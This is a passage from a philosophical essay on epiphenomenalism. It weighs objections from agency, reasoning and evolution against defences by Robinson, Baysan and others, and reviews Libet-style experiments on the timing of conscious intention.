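An epiphenomenalist can still appeal to simplicity. At any moment a person is aware of many experiences, such as the colours of a room, the sound of traffic and an ache in one shoulder. They could in principle find that these match the current state of their brain in an orderly way. It is simpler to suppose that the laws linking brain states to experiences also held yesterday than that they began this morning. This is a respectable reason, and scientists rely on something like it when they assume that the laws of physics will not change overnight. But scientists can also point to traces of the past, such as fossils and old starlight. Experiences that cause nothing leave no traces, so an epiphenomenalist's only reason to believe that yesterday's toothache hurt is the assumption that the laws were the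 same then.

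## Whether an agent remains if thoughts do not move the body

Even if people can know about experiences that have no effects, general epiphenomenalism implies that nobody has ever moved a finger because of a conscious decision. Most philosophers find this so hard to accept that they reject any theory of the mind that implies it.

### How firmly philosophers reject the view

Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". He called the fear of being committed to such a view "epiphobia", a word Baysan uses in the title *Rejecting Epiphobia*. Baysan also quotes Terence Horgan, who called epiphenomenalism an "outrageous offense against common-sense", and Tyler Burge, who saw no real hope that it could become credible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has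 collected similar verdicts from as far back as 1901. In 1953, A. C. Ewing thought it silly to adopt a philosophy whose denial is "implied by us every time we do anything". The same article says that ordinary people find epiphenomenalism preposterous, which is probably true, but it cites no evidence.

Philosophers often argue against a rival theory by showing that it implies epiphenomenalism, as if that settled the matter. This habit is better evidence of how widely they reject epiphenomenalism than a few strong quotations are. Davidson's critics argued this way against his theory that mental events are physical events, and David Lewis did so against the idea that tasting Vegemite gives people a special kind of information. William Robinson, an epiphenomenalist, complains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that most recent writers take a "somewhat dogmatic position" against the view.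 Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, says much the same.

Baysan names only Robinson, Lyons and Tammelleo as recent defenders of epiphenomenalism. It also has defenders outside philosophy, including the psychologists Peter Halligan and David Oakley, who hold that awareness accompanies some of what the brain produces but has no effects of its own (Closer to Truth, *Halligan and Oakley's Species-Enhancing Epiphenomenalism*).

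### Whether it is obvious that pains and thoughts have effects

The shortest objection to epiphenomenalism, and perhaps the one that has persuaded the most people, is that pains, thoughts and feelings obviously make a difference to what people do. On this view, nobody can seriously suppose that all human behaviour would be the same without them. Richard Taylor, whose 1963 statement of the objection is the usual example, found the theory "quite impossible to believe".

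Jackson answered with an example from the cinema. The image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen, and the image of John Wayne's head at once moves the same way. The film and the projector produce both movements, but someone who knew nothing about films would think the first image clearly caused the second to move, and would see this confirmed in one western after another. Jackson concluded that even when one thing often follows another and the connection looks obvious, a broader theory may show that both are effects of something else.

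The film analogy is a good answer to the claim that the effects of pain are obvious, but it gives no reason to think that pain is like the image of the fist. We can confirm that the image doesn't move the head by visiting the projection room, or by cutting out the fist and watching the head still jerk back, but nobody can remove a pain, leave the brain activity that produces it, and see whether the hand still goes under the cold tap. So the epiphenomenalist's broader theory has to rest on the arguments for dualism and causal closure. Someone who is surer that pain has effects than that those arguments are sound can reasonably go on believing that it has them.

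The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that feeling one thought lead to another, for example while working through a proof, does not show that a person's mind is different from a cinema screen. It uses a comparison from John Lachs, in which a moving car casts a sequence of shadows on the road. Someone who watches the shadows does not see one cause the next. Similarly, thoughts would feel the same whether they caused one another or merely followed one another. This seems right, and it counts equally against anyone who claims to have noticed that their thoughts do nothing.

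In *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, Robinson (2003) denies that people have the intuition Taylor appeals to. According to Robinson, people instead find it obvious that they would not normally say "that hurts" unless something hurt. Epiphenomenalists agree, since they think the words and the pain have a common cause. Nobody knows by intuition what causes their words, or even that they have neurons. But this understates what most people believe. Someone who says they took an aspirin because their head hurt thinks, perhaps mistakenly, that the headache made them take it, and not just that headaches and aspirins tend to go together.

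Robinson also tries to make the opposite intuition more vivid. Muscles contract because nerve endings release chemicals, which they do because charged atoms have passed through tiny gates in the nerve cells' membranes. He thinks anyone who keeps this machinery in mind will find it hard to believe that something could bypass it. He adds a point from the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. A novelist might need three or four pages to describe two seconds of experience, but even a spoken report of those two seconds requires millions of events at the junctions between neurons. Robinson doubts that something so simple could determine something so complicated. Yet simple causes often have complicated effects when they set off a complicated mechanism, as when one blast on a referee's whistle changes what twenty-two players are doing.

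### The land of the Epiphens

Ewing complained that everyone assumes epiphenomenalism is false whenever they do anything. The philosopher Julian Baggini's story *The Land of the Epiphens* imagines people who do not assume this. Dirk, a visitor from Earth, is in a bar on the planet Epiphenia with a local called Huxley, who says "Gee, I could kill for a beer" and orders one. Dirk protests that the thought of wanting a beer must have had some effect on the order. Huxley finds this idiotic, because his brain and body were already preparing to order and the thought popped into his head as a result. The Epiphens discovered long ago that thoughts do not cause actions, and are used to it.

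Life on Epiphenia feels just like life on Earth and differs only in what the inhabitants believe about it. The commentary on the story considers someone who finally solves a difficult problem in logic, a case where conscious thinking seems to matter most. It suggests that the brain may do the computing while the thinking merely accompanies it, just as a boiling pot makes noise that does not cook the egg. Solutions often seem to come to people without their choosing them.

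The story makes it plausible that someone could believe the theory and still go to the bar. It cannot show that real people would be as relaxed about it as the Epiphens, since Baggini made them that way. Nor does being able to live with a belief make it true. Testing epiphenomenalism by how its believers would live is also odd, because if Huxley is right, neither his conscious belief in the theory nor Dirk's disbelief affects how either of them lives.

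The harder question is whether Huxley ordered the beer at all, or merely had a thought about beer while his mouth produced an order.

### Acting for a reason

Jaegwon Kim thought that philosophers care about mental causation chiefly because they care about human agency. Christian List (2019) spent a chapter of a book on free will arguing against epiphenomenalism, because he holds that a free action must have the appropriate mental states among its causes. The objection runs:

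1. A bodily movement is an action only if the person's mental states help to cause it. Otherwise it is like a spasm.
2. According to general epiphenomenalism, mental states never help to cause bodily movements.
3. So, if general epiphenomenalism is true, nobody ever performs a bodily action.

If free will requires being able to act, and moral responsibility requires free will, then those go too.

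In 1963, Donald Davidson gave an influential argument for the first line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a man who wants to telephone his mistress but also wants to be rid of that desire, and believes that telephoning his psychiatrist would help. When he walks to the phone, he has two reasons for doing so but may be acting on only one. Davidson argued that the reason the man acts on is the one that causes him to walk.

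An epiphenomenalist can say that the reason a person acts on is the one produced by the same brain event that causes the action. But a thought can meet this condition without being the person's reason for acting. Suppose a hypnotist has told a woman to open a window at six o'clock, and as she opens it her brain produces the thought that the room is stuffy. The thought and the movement have a common cause, and the thought makes sense of the movement, but she did not open the window because the room was stuffy. To distinguish her from someone who really wanted fresh air, the epiphenomenalist can add that the brain activity by which people normally detect stuffy rooms played no part in moving her arm. But then the brain activity fully explains the action, and the conscious reason is at best a sign of which activity it was.

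Another reply is to adopt a weaker condition for freedom. Many philosophers think people are free if they do what they choose and would have done something else had they chosen to. Elzein (2020), in *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, points out that evidence about unconscious brain activity before a choice does not threaten this ability. Even general epiphenomenalists can keep it in a way. If Huxley had chosen a lemonade, his brain would have been in a different state, and he would have ordered one. Equally, there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, but barometers do not control the weather. If choices are related to actions only in this way, the ability to do as one chooses does not amount to control.

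### Baysan's defence

The agency objection is about views on which no mental state moves the body. Baysan argues that most views called epiphenomenalism are not like this:

1. People are agents as long as their mental states cause their actions.
2. A cause can have features that contribute nothing to its effect, as the colour of a brick contributes nothing when the brick breaks a window.
3. Most kinds of epiphenomenalism deny only that certain mental states, or certain features of them, have effects. They still allow some mental states to cause actions.
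4. So most kinds of epiphenomenalism leave people as agents.

In Baysan's example, Hilda touches a hot stove. She cries out and snatches her hand away, but those are reflexes, so her agency is not yet in question. A moment later she decides to run cold water over her hand, and does so. If qualia are inert, the painfulness of her experience played no part in this. But the experience itself may have played a part through its other properties, and so may her decision.

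Hilda would say that she turned on the tap because it hurt. Baysan accepts that she would be wrong, but replies that people are often wrong about their reasons, and often fail to do what they think best, without ceasing to be agents. But this mistake is less ordinary than occasionally misjudging one's motives, because everyone would make it every time they acted on a feeling. Still, Hilda makes a decision that causes her to turn on the tap, which general epiphenomenalism rules out.

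What beliefs are about poses a harder problem for the defence. Suppose a parent who believes there is water in the bath puts a toddler in it. If a thought is about water partly because of what fills the local rivers, the fact that it is about water may play no part in moving the parent's arms. Baysan replies that the belief still causes the action, but on the standard theory of action, beliefs and desires must move people at least partly because of what they are about. Baysan admits the conflict and suggests that this kind of epiphenomenalist should reject the standard theory.

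That is a serious consequence, because if beliefs moved people only in the way that a soprano's high note breaks a window, whatever word she is singing, it would be hard to say that anyone acted on a belief. The bath example is fairly mild, though, because a parent on a planet with some other bathable liquid would have an equally good reason to do the same thing. Whatever the two parents' beliefs have in common could therefore still explain what they do.

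Baysan does not defend the view that no mental state causes anything, and says the agency objection to it is "spot on" if acting requires mental causes. Other epiphenomenalists hold that mental states cause other mental states but nothing physical. Baysan lists this as a separate kind of epiphenomenalism but does not discuss it separately when defending agency. The defense fails for this view too, because turning a tap is a physical event and so Hilda's decision cannot cause it. Baysan's argument therefore applies to qualia epiphenomenalism but to neither version of general epiphenomenalism. Even under qualia epiphenomenalism, it does not fully defend agency if inert qualia make thoughts inert to the extent that the qualia change them, since Hilda's decision came from her pain.

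Baysan answers the full-strength view differently, by arguing that most of the theories accused of implying it do not. The usual argument that they do is Kim's exclusion argument, which Baysan answers with a point from Karen Bennett. When two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, the victim would still have died if either had fired without the other. But if a certain brain state cannot possibly occur without pain, nobody can ask what would have happened if it had, so the brain state and the pain are not separate causes like the two shots.

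Kevin Morris has objected that this makes Kim's problem disappear without explaining anything about how minds and brains are related. It also works only for physicalists, who think that the brain state makes the pain inevitable in every possible world. Baysan suggests that dualists can avoid the problem by rejecting causal closure, but this doesn't help dualists who want to keep closure, who are the most likely to become epiphenomenalists.

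### Losing oneself

In 1982 Jackson thanked Alec Hyslop and John Lucas for convincing him that the usual objections to inert qualia have no real force. In a 1998 paper, Hyslop made many points in favour of epiphenomenalism but did not accept it. He thought that people would lose their selves if consciousness had no effect on their choices. In that case, he wrote, "We go piggy-back, and we cannot get off." When someone's eyebrows go up, for example, the body and brain have raised them, and the person has played no part.

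This is consistent, because Jackson had defended only the claim that qualia are inert, whereas Hyslop was worried about consciousness as a whole. For the same reason, Baysan's paper does not answer Hyslop, although the Stanford Encyclopedia cites it as arguing to the contrary. Besides its reply that acting and being moved can feel different because the brain states differ, the encyclopedia points out that an epiphenomenalist can distinguish actions produced by a normally working brain from those that result from disease, another person's manipulation, or a situation that overwhelms someone's ability to reason. Courts and families care about these distinctions, none of which requires conscious thoughts to have effects.

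Broad had explained the difference in feeling in more detail, in a passage that Steve Bayne reprints in *An Excerpt from C. D. Broad Defending Epiphenomenalism*. He proposed that people feel passive when an unconscious process becomes conscious, and active when a connected series of conscious events gives way to an unconscious process. When someone sticks a pin into you, the pain follows unconscious events in your body and does not continue anything already going on in your mind. When you decide to get up, the decision ends a conscious process of deliberation, and what follows is mostly unconscious activity in nerves and muscles, along with the sensations of moving.

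Broad's account cannot be quite right, because someone who falls asleep while planning a holiday goes from a connected series of thoughts to an unconscious process but does not feel active. Broad could presumably require that the series end in a decision. But he was explaining only why people have the two feelings, and he accepted that they are mistaken about what the feelings show if epiphenomenalism is true. Hyslop could agree with all of this and still say that he had lost what mattered to him.

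Robinson replied to Hyslop that the sense of loss comes from applying the wrong model of control. When people drive to a grocery store, they know where they want to go and make the car go there. To control their thinking in the same way, they would have to know in advance which thoughts they ought to have and then make themselves have them, but by then they would already have had the thoughts. So nobody controls their thinking like this, whether or not epiphenomenalism is true, and nobody should be upset to learn that their brain produces their thoughts.

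Robinson is right that people do not choose each thought before they have it, but this does not answer Hyslop's complaint that, under epiphenomenalism, a conscious decision does nothing once people have made it. In the drive to the store, for example, the driver consciously intends to go there, and on the ordinary view that intention helps to steer the car. General epiphenomenalists must deny this even when the model of control fits perfectly.

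### Whether arguing would be pointless

On Epiphenia, Huxley tries to explain to Dirk that thoughts do nothing. Philosophers often associate Karl Popper with the objection that such efforts are self-defeating. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the objection, if epiphenomenalism is true, rational considerations cannot influence what anyone believes or does, so it is useless to offer any.

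The conclusion is too strong. When Huxley speaks, the sounds affect Dirk's brain, which may then make Dirk say something different. His brain may even respond better to good arguments than to bad ones. A calculator multiplies correctly because engineers arranged its circuits to follow the rules of arithmetic, and learning might similarly make a brain sensitive to whether a conclusion follows from its premises. So an epiphenomenalist can still expect arguing to change what other people say.

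According to epiphenomenalism, Dirk's conscious understanding of an argument has no effect on what he says next. If mental states can cause other mental states, his understanding may cause him to feel convinced, but neither the understanding nor the conviction helps to produce the words "you're right". How bad this is depends on what counts as reasoning. If the processing in Dirk's brain counts, then he still says "you're right" as a result of reasoning, but if reasoning has to be conscious, it has never caused anyone to say anything in an argument.

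In favour of the brain, Robinson notes that people rarely say a sentence silently before saying it aloud. Nor could sensible speech always depend on an earlier thought with the same content. If words needed such a thought to be more than babble, that thought would need an earlier one, and so on without end. At some point the brain has to produce something meaningful without copying it, and Robinson sees no reason why this should not happen when a person speaks.

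The regress is a good argument against the view that speaking is like reading aloud from a script of thoughts, but the objection from reasoning does not depend on that view. It requires only that understanding a reason sometimes changes what a person goes on to say. Robinson himself allows that people sometimes work something out in silent speech and state the conclusion later. It is natural to think that the conscious working-out made a difference in such cases, and the regress is no reason to deny it.

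### Feelings, decisions and persons

Hyslop's complaint and the agency objection are persuasive partly because they conflate three claims. Suppose again that Huxley decides to order a beer. One might say that the way the decision feels has no effect, that the decision itself has no effect, or that Huxley does nothing. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and each matters to a different idea of what a self is.

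The claim that feelings have no effects matters most to someone who thinks of the self as a subject of experience that acts because of how things feel. Elzein argues that the claim is no great threat to agency. She distinguishes how a mental state feels, what it is about, and whether the person can report it and reason with it. A sleepwalker is not acting, because they are unaware of what they are doing. But a driver who signals a turn without noticing is acting, because they could easily tell a passenger what they were doing and why. On her account, awareness marks out the brain processes that respond to a person's goals and values, but it need not cause anything. She finds it strange to suppose that the raw feeling of making a choice could cause the choice.

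That is plausible for decisions, which often involve little feeling, but less plausible for pain. Hilda's only reasons to run cold water over her hand are how it feels and what might happen to it, so if the feeling has no effect, one of her reasons has no effect. For a self that is essentially a planner, weighing goals and acting on them, this loss would go unnoticed most of the day, but not when it is in pain.

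If the decision has no effect, the planner's status as an agent is also in doubt, whatever the planner is made of. Elzein thinks agency would be seriously threatened if what people believe and want made no difference to what they do. Huxley could not answer this just by saying that he is his brain and that his brain ordered the beer, because his brain also digests the beer, and he does not do that for a reason.

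In *Précis of William S. Robinson's Epiphenomenal Mind*, a summary of his 2019 book, Robinson argues that no part of a brain could be a belief or a desire by itself, because the same part, connected differently to the rest, would contribute to quite different behaviour. Wanting a beer therefore has to be a state of the whole brain. He concludes that it could not combine with a belief to push the body into action, since a whole brain cannot interact with itself. People's behaviour is instead a symptom of how their brains are organised. On this view Huxley does want a beer, and his order shows it, but there was no separate event of wanting that either moved his mouth or failed to.

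This makes epiphenomenalism much less troubling, but perhaps by giving it up. Robinson made a comparison in 2003 with a pump: an engineer could explain how it moves water by describing its parts, without mentioning that it is a pump, yet it would be absurd to say that pumps do not move water. If wanting a beer is a way the whole brain is organised, and that organisation is why a person orders one at a bar, it seems just as absurd to say that the wanting had nothing to do with the ordering. But if the conscious thought "I could kill for a beer" is something extra that the brain produces, the comparison does not show that the thought has any effects.

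Whether Huxley himself did anything depends on whether his brain is part of him. Elzein observes that if unconscious brain processes are part of the agent, the agent can start an action even though awareness does not. A powerless consciousness means a powerless person only if the agent is something apart from the brain, such as Descartes's soul. The same would be true of a self made up entirely of experience, which is the version Yetter-Chappell mostly uses. Hyslop's image of riding piggy-back assumes a self of this sort, since it requires a rider as well as something to ride on. Someone who thinks they are a human being, brain included, can reply that there is no rider and that they move their own eyebrows, even if general epiphenomenalism is true and no conscious thought ever causes the movement.

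The choice also affects who deserves blame. Robinson holds that people are responsible for their actions but, except in very special circumstances, not for being the people who perform them. He infers that praise and punishment can be justified, but that everyone in an unfortunate state deserves compassion. This makes sense if the person includes the brain that produced the action. If the person were only a stream of experience, imprisoning a thief would make the person suffer for what the brain had done.

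## What evolution and laboratory experiments show about conscious causes

Both sides of the debate over whether conscious experiences move the body have appealed to scientific evidence. Critics of epiphenomenalism cite evolution, because natural selection favours traits that do something useful. Its defenders cite experiments in which the brain seems to begin a movement before the person decides to make it.

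### The polar bear's coat

The earliest living things presumably felt nothing, so human feelings must have evolved. Natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects how an organism fares, and if feelings have no effects, it is hard to see how they could have helped our ancestors survive. Popper and Eccles made this objection in *The Self and Its Brain*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes it to James and the Victorian biologist George Romanes.

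Jackson replied in 1982 with the example of the polar bear's thick coat, which keeps the bear warm enough to survive in the Arctic but is so heavy that it slows the bear down. This is consistent with Darwin's theory because the bear could not have had the warmth without the weight, and the warmth was worth it. We should therefore expect natural selection to produce traits that are either useful or by-products of something useful. Jackson thought that qualia are by-products of very useful brain processes.

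This answers the simple objection, but the comparison is of limited help because we know why a thick coat is heavy, whereas nobody knows why any brain process should produce a feeling. Jackson admitted that this was a mystery and gave an evolutionary reason for it: understanding how qualia arise would not have helped our ancestors survive. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose sciences work well on the ocean floor. Some suspect that these sciences leave something out but can never say how it fits in, and people may be in the same position. That is a fair reason not to expect an explanation of everything. However, selection would not have favoured animals that could notice qualia that have no effects either, so an epiphenomenalist still needs another account of how people know about them, such as direct acquaintance.

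Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness is an adaptation. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit replies to a critic who doubts that it is.

### Why harmful things hurt

The polar-bear reply allows feelings to exist without being useful, but it does not explain why we have the feelings we do. James pointed out that suffocation, burns, wounds and hunger are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. This is easy to explain if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would hold its head under water and die within minutes. But if feelings have no effect, an animal could enjoy being burned and still pull away from the fire, or find breathing painful and still breathe. James saw no reason why feelings should then match what helps and harms us.

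He admitted exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy even though it is harmful. He thought these exceptions concerned experiences that are not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Adolf Fick, who remarked that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it from birth or have nerves that could tolerate it.

Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps. In simplified form, they are:

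1. For the most part, what benefits us feels pleasant and what harms us feels unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do have effects, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they do not.

The conclusion is only a comparison, so an epiphenomenalist could accept it and still think other considerations favour their theory. But Robinson, himself an epiphenomenalist, calls the argument formidable and accepts that his side has to answer it.

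James also thought the human brain so sensitive to slight influences that its behaviour would be as random as dice throws unless something biased it, and he proposed that consciousness does this. He pointed out that consciousness is intense when someone hesitates before a dangerous leap and faint when they act out of habit, as one would expect if it helped with difficult choices. This argument is weaker, because an epiphenomenalist can say that the brain does extra work when a choice is hard, and that the extra work makes the experience vivid.

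### Whether pain looks like an adaptation

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that the by-product reply underestimates James. James knew about by-products and thought the paralysing fear of heights was one, because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. By contrast, nearly everyone feels the pains of burning and suffocation, and these pains correspond closely to particular kinds of damage.

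Biologists treat complexity and precision as signs that selection has shaped a trait, even when they don't know what the trait is for. Klein's example is the pecten, an elaborate structure full of blood vessels inside a bird's eye, which biologists took to be an adaptation before they had a good account of its function. He argues that human pains are similarly complex, citing the writer Grant Allen's 1877 catalogue of them, which runs from chapped lips to gallstones. Allen also observed that greater damage generally hurts more, so a broken limb hurts more than a pulled hair. Klein concludes that this arrangement looks like a product of selection, which it could not be if pains had no effects.

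An epiphenomenalist can reply that the complexity is in the brain. To respond sensibly to a broken leg and a pulled hair, an animal needs nerves that distinguish the two, and natural selection explains why it has them. If a fairly simple bridging law turns a stronger alarm signal in the brain into a stronger pain, pains will be as finely graded as the signals. I think this answers the argument from complexity well, but it leaves open James's question of why the law turns alarm signals into pain rather than pleasure.

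### Robinson's answer to James

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Robinson's answer in outline. Applied to a hungry child eating a peach, it goes like this:

1. Events in the child's sensory systems cause the taste of the peach.
2. Other events, in the reward system, make the child go on eating and look for peaches in future. Belonging to the reward system just means having effects of this kind on behaviour, or the opposite effects of stopping and avoiding.
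3. "Pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to whatever conscious effect is produced by the reward events that make someone continue or repeat what they are doing.
4. Both the sensory events and the reward events affect behaviour, so natural selection can shape them, along with the connections between them.
5. Selection favours children in whom nourishing food sets off the kind of reward event that leads to more eating.
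6. So nourishing food generally comes with pleasure.

Animals plausibly have both systems. Reward events allow quick decisions, and the senses provide the detail needed for longer-term planning. An animal does best if the two work together.

The third step is the doubtful one. Suppose under different bridging laws, the reward events in the child's brain produced the feeling we call agony. The child would keep reaching for peaches and say they were lovely. By Robinson's definition, the feeling would count as pleasure, but it would still be agony. James was asking why eating feels the way it does, and a rule about what "pleasure" refers to does not explain that. For the rule to explain it, Robinson would have to hold that nothing produced by those reward events could feel like agony, and it is hard to see how an epiphenomenalist could support that claim.

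In a 2014 paper, Robinson offers a different defence, that rival theories may do no better. The philosopher Joseph Corabi had argued that interactionists cannot explain the match by selection alone. If pleasure had repelled animals and pain had attracted them, selection would have favoured animals that found food painful, because they would have eaten more. To explain why food is pleasant, an interactionist has to assume that pleasure attracts, which needs explaining as much as the epiphenomenalist's laws do.

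Physicalists face a similar difficulty. Suppose neuroscientists discover that pleasure is identical with a certain kind of neural event. Without investigating, nobody could have ruled out that this kind of event was pain instead. In that case, the neurons would have behaved the same way, and people would have sought out what hurt them. Robinson infers that James's argument helps physicalists less than they tend to suppose.

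### Psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett generalise the puzzle in *Psychophysical Harmony*, their term for the many ways in which experiences fit with brain states, and with each other, that seem extremely lucky. They separate the question of why bodily damage causes pain from the question of why the brain state that makes people avoid something feels like pain. Natural selection can explain the first, given that pain goes with avoidance, but not the second, because it acts on organisms and not on the laws that link brains to experiences. If those laws had swapped pain and pleasure, people would have avoided pleasure and willingly inflicted pain on their own children.

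What people say about their experiences also tends to be true, and Cutter and Crummett argue that a common cause does not explain this. They compare two machines. The first always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH". The second makes a high-pitched sound before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before it prints "LOUD". A mechanism inside the first machine could explain why its sounds and words go together, but the second would need further explanation because its words also describe its sounds.

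This bears on Robinson's defence of self-knowledge. A common cause can ensure that whenever a patient says "this pain is worse than the last one", her brain is in a state that produces some particular experience. But if different laws linked brain states to experiences, the same words might have accompanied a milder pain or a buzzing noise. Cutter and Crummett accept, as Yetter-Chappell does, that some simple reports would stay true under other laws. But a comparison, such as the claim that one colour looks more like a second than a third, would be false if the laws had rearranged the colours in certain ways.

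Cutter and Crummett, like Robinson, think that interactionists and most physicalists have the same problem. A physicalist might answer that pain just is the state that produces avoidance, and that nobody has to explain why a thing is itself. Cutter and Crummett reply that physicalism in general says only that pain is some physical or functional state. Before looking at the evidence, we would have no reason to expect that state to be the one that produces avoidance. They set aside physicalists who think that nothing about experience is left open once the physical facts are known. On that view, which Jackson later held, there is no lucky match between pain and avoidance to explain.

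Pautz, whose work Cutter and Crummett draw on, denies that there must be a puzzle whenever experiences and brain states could have occurred without each other. His version, the normative harmony problem, depends on what experiences give people reason to do. Pain, for instance, is bad and gives a person reason to get rid of it, and the accompanying brain state makes the person do just that. Someone with no body who felt what a torture victim feels would surely be in a bad state, even though they could not avoid anything. This counts against trying to remove the coincidence between pain's badness and the brain state's effects by saying that pain is bad only because people avoid it.

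Cutter and Crummett think the best explanation is that God, or something else that favours what is valuable, arranged the laws. They illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose someone starts out thinking that God's existence is a tenth as probable as God's non-existence, and that harmony is fifty times more likely if God exists. Then:

new odds = 50 × 1/10 = 5

So God's existence becomes five times as probable as the alternative. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the figure of fifty, which they consider very conservative. Defending that figure requires judging how probable harmonious laws would be if nobody designed them, and it is unclear how to do this when the possible laws have no obvious list or weighting. Pautz objects that one could just as well use the amount of suffering in the world to infer a God who loves suffering. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*,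 Schmid asks a more basic question, which is why the laws match the physical states of the universe in a way that yields any experience at all.

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has a different solution, which would restore James's argument. She holds that if pain has any effects, it must dispose people to try to get rid of it. If so, pain could not have attracted animals, and selection would explain why harmful things hurt. An epiphenomenalist could not use this explanation, because it requires pain to have effects. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain making people try to prolong it for its own sake, but they can conceive of it having quite different physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world.

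If they are right, the match between pain and harm gives little reason to prefer interactionism to epiphenomenalism, because both views need laws of just the right kind. If Mørch is right, the match is good evidence that pain has effects. Facts about which animals survived cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether the nature of pain limits what it could do.

### Libet's clock

Laboratory experiments seem to offer more direct evidence. The best known are by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who published the first results in 1983. He asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning when. They watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes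 voluntary movements. It is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so Libet averaged the recordings from about forty movements at a time.

On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, and people reported the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before, so the brain signal came about 350 milliseconds earlier than the urge. Many people concluded that the brain had already started the movement and that the conscious urge came too late to contribute. Libet thought that a person might still veto the movement in the time that remained.

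Even if all these timings are correct, the conclusion does not follow, because the urge still comes before the movement. The early brain activity might cause the urge, which might then help to cause the movement. Interactionists already believe that the brain causes conscious states, so brain activity before the urge should not surprise them. The result is a problem only for someone who thinks that a conscious decision starts without any prior cause, as a soul's might.

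It is also uncertain how accurately people can match the moment of an urge to the position of a moving spot. Dennett was among those who criticised Libet's conclusions. An epiphenomenalist who relies on the experiment has to treat people's reports as good evidence of when they felt the urge, while denying that the urge helped to produce the reports. This is consistent if the urge and the reports have a common cause, but the experiment still cannot support epiphenomenalism without the defence of self-knowledge that Robinson and others have tried to provide.

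### Decisions and accumulated noise

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered another explanation of the readiness potential. Activity in the brain rises and falls at random all the time. They proposed that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when this activity happens to cross a threshold. In their model, the activity x changes over each short interval as follows:

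change in x = (I − kx) × time + random noise

I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The leak term, kx, pulls the activity x back down, more strongly the higher it gets. Together they keep x just below the threshold most of the time, until a run of upward noise carries it over.

Libet aligned his recordings at the moment of movement and averaged the activity before it. In the model, x must have been rising just before each crossing, so the average shows a smooth build-up even though nothing had been decided when it began. Similarly, if you recorded the height of the sea only in the seconds before a wave came over the harbour wall, you would always find the water rising, but that would not mean the wave was certain to come over when the rise began.

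Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by sometimes interrupting people with a click and having them move as quickly as possible when they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow drift in voltage like the start of a readiness potential. The click came at unpredictable times, so nobody could have been preparing for it. People seem to have responded quickly when the noise had already brought them close to the threshold.

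If this model is right, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and at about the time people report the urge. The 350 milliseconds would then not be evidence that the decision came before people were conscious of it. But the urge still might not contribute to the movement, since crossing the threshold might produce both.

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer interval in 2008. Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they liked. Letters on a screen changed every half second, and afterwards each person reported which letter had been showing when they decided. A computer program could use activity at the front of the brain, and in a region further back, to predict which button a person would choose up to seven seconds before they were aware of deciding.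 The blood-flow signal that the scanner measures lags behind brain activity, so the activity may have begun about ten seconds before they were aware.

However, those predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. We would expect this if people were leaning slightly towards one button but had not yet chosen, so the predictions do not show that the choice was already inevitable.

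Recordings from inside the brain allow more accurate predictions, but over shorter intervals. In 2011 Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. Using the activity of about 250 neurons in an area involved in preparing movements, they could predict an urge to move with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time at which patients said they felt it. So there is good evidence that brain activity leads up to an urge, as almost everyone in this dispute would expect.

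The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common criticism of Libet's experiments, that the choices in them are too trivial to tell us about decisions like whether to accept a job. Uri Maoz and colleagues tested this in 2019 by asking people to choose between charities that might receive a thousand dollars. The readiness potential, the brain signal Libet measured, appeared when both charities would receive the same amount whatever the person chose, but it was largely missing when the choice affected which charity got the money. The signal may therefore occur mainly in decisions that people have no reason to make one way or the other.

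A 2025 study by Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues found that brain activity and conscious intention began much closer together in time. The participant was paralysed and had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. A computer read signals from the electrodes and stimulated the participant's arm muscles, so that the hand moved when the participant intended it to. Neurons in that part of the brain became active at about the time the participant reported beginning to intend the movement. The study had only one participant, and other brain areas may well have been active earlier. But the result makes it harder to treat a long delay between brain activity and conscious intention as a general fact about human action.

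### Mistakes about control and about reasons

Other experiments test whether people can tell what caused their own behaviour. In 1999 Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people rest their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together move a cursor over a picture of small objects, stopping about every thirty seconds. One of the two secretly worked for the experimenters and, on some trials, forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, while the other heard the word "swan" through headphones.

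The real participants then rated how much they had intended each stop. They gave higher ratings when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner concluded that people feel they have willed an action when a thought consistent with the action comes just before it and they notice no other cause. He did not think this feeling is a direct perception of the thought causing the action.

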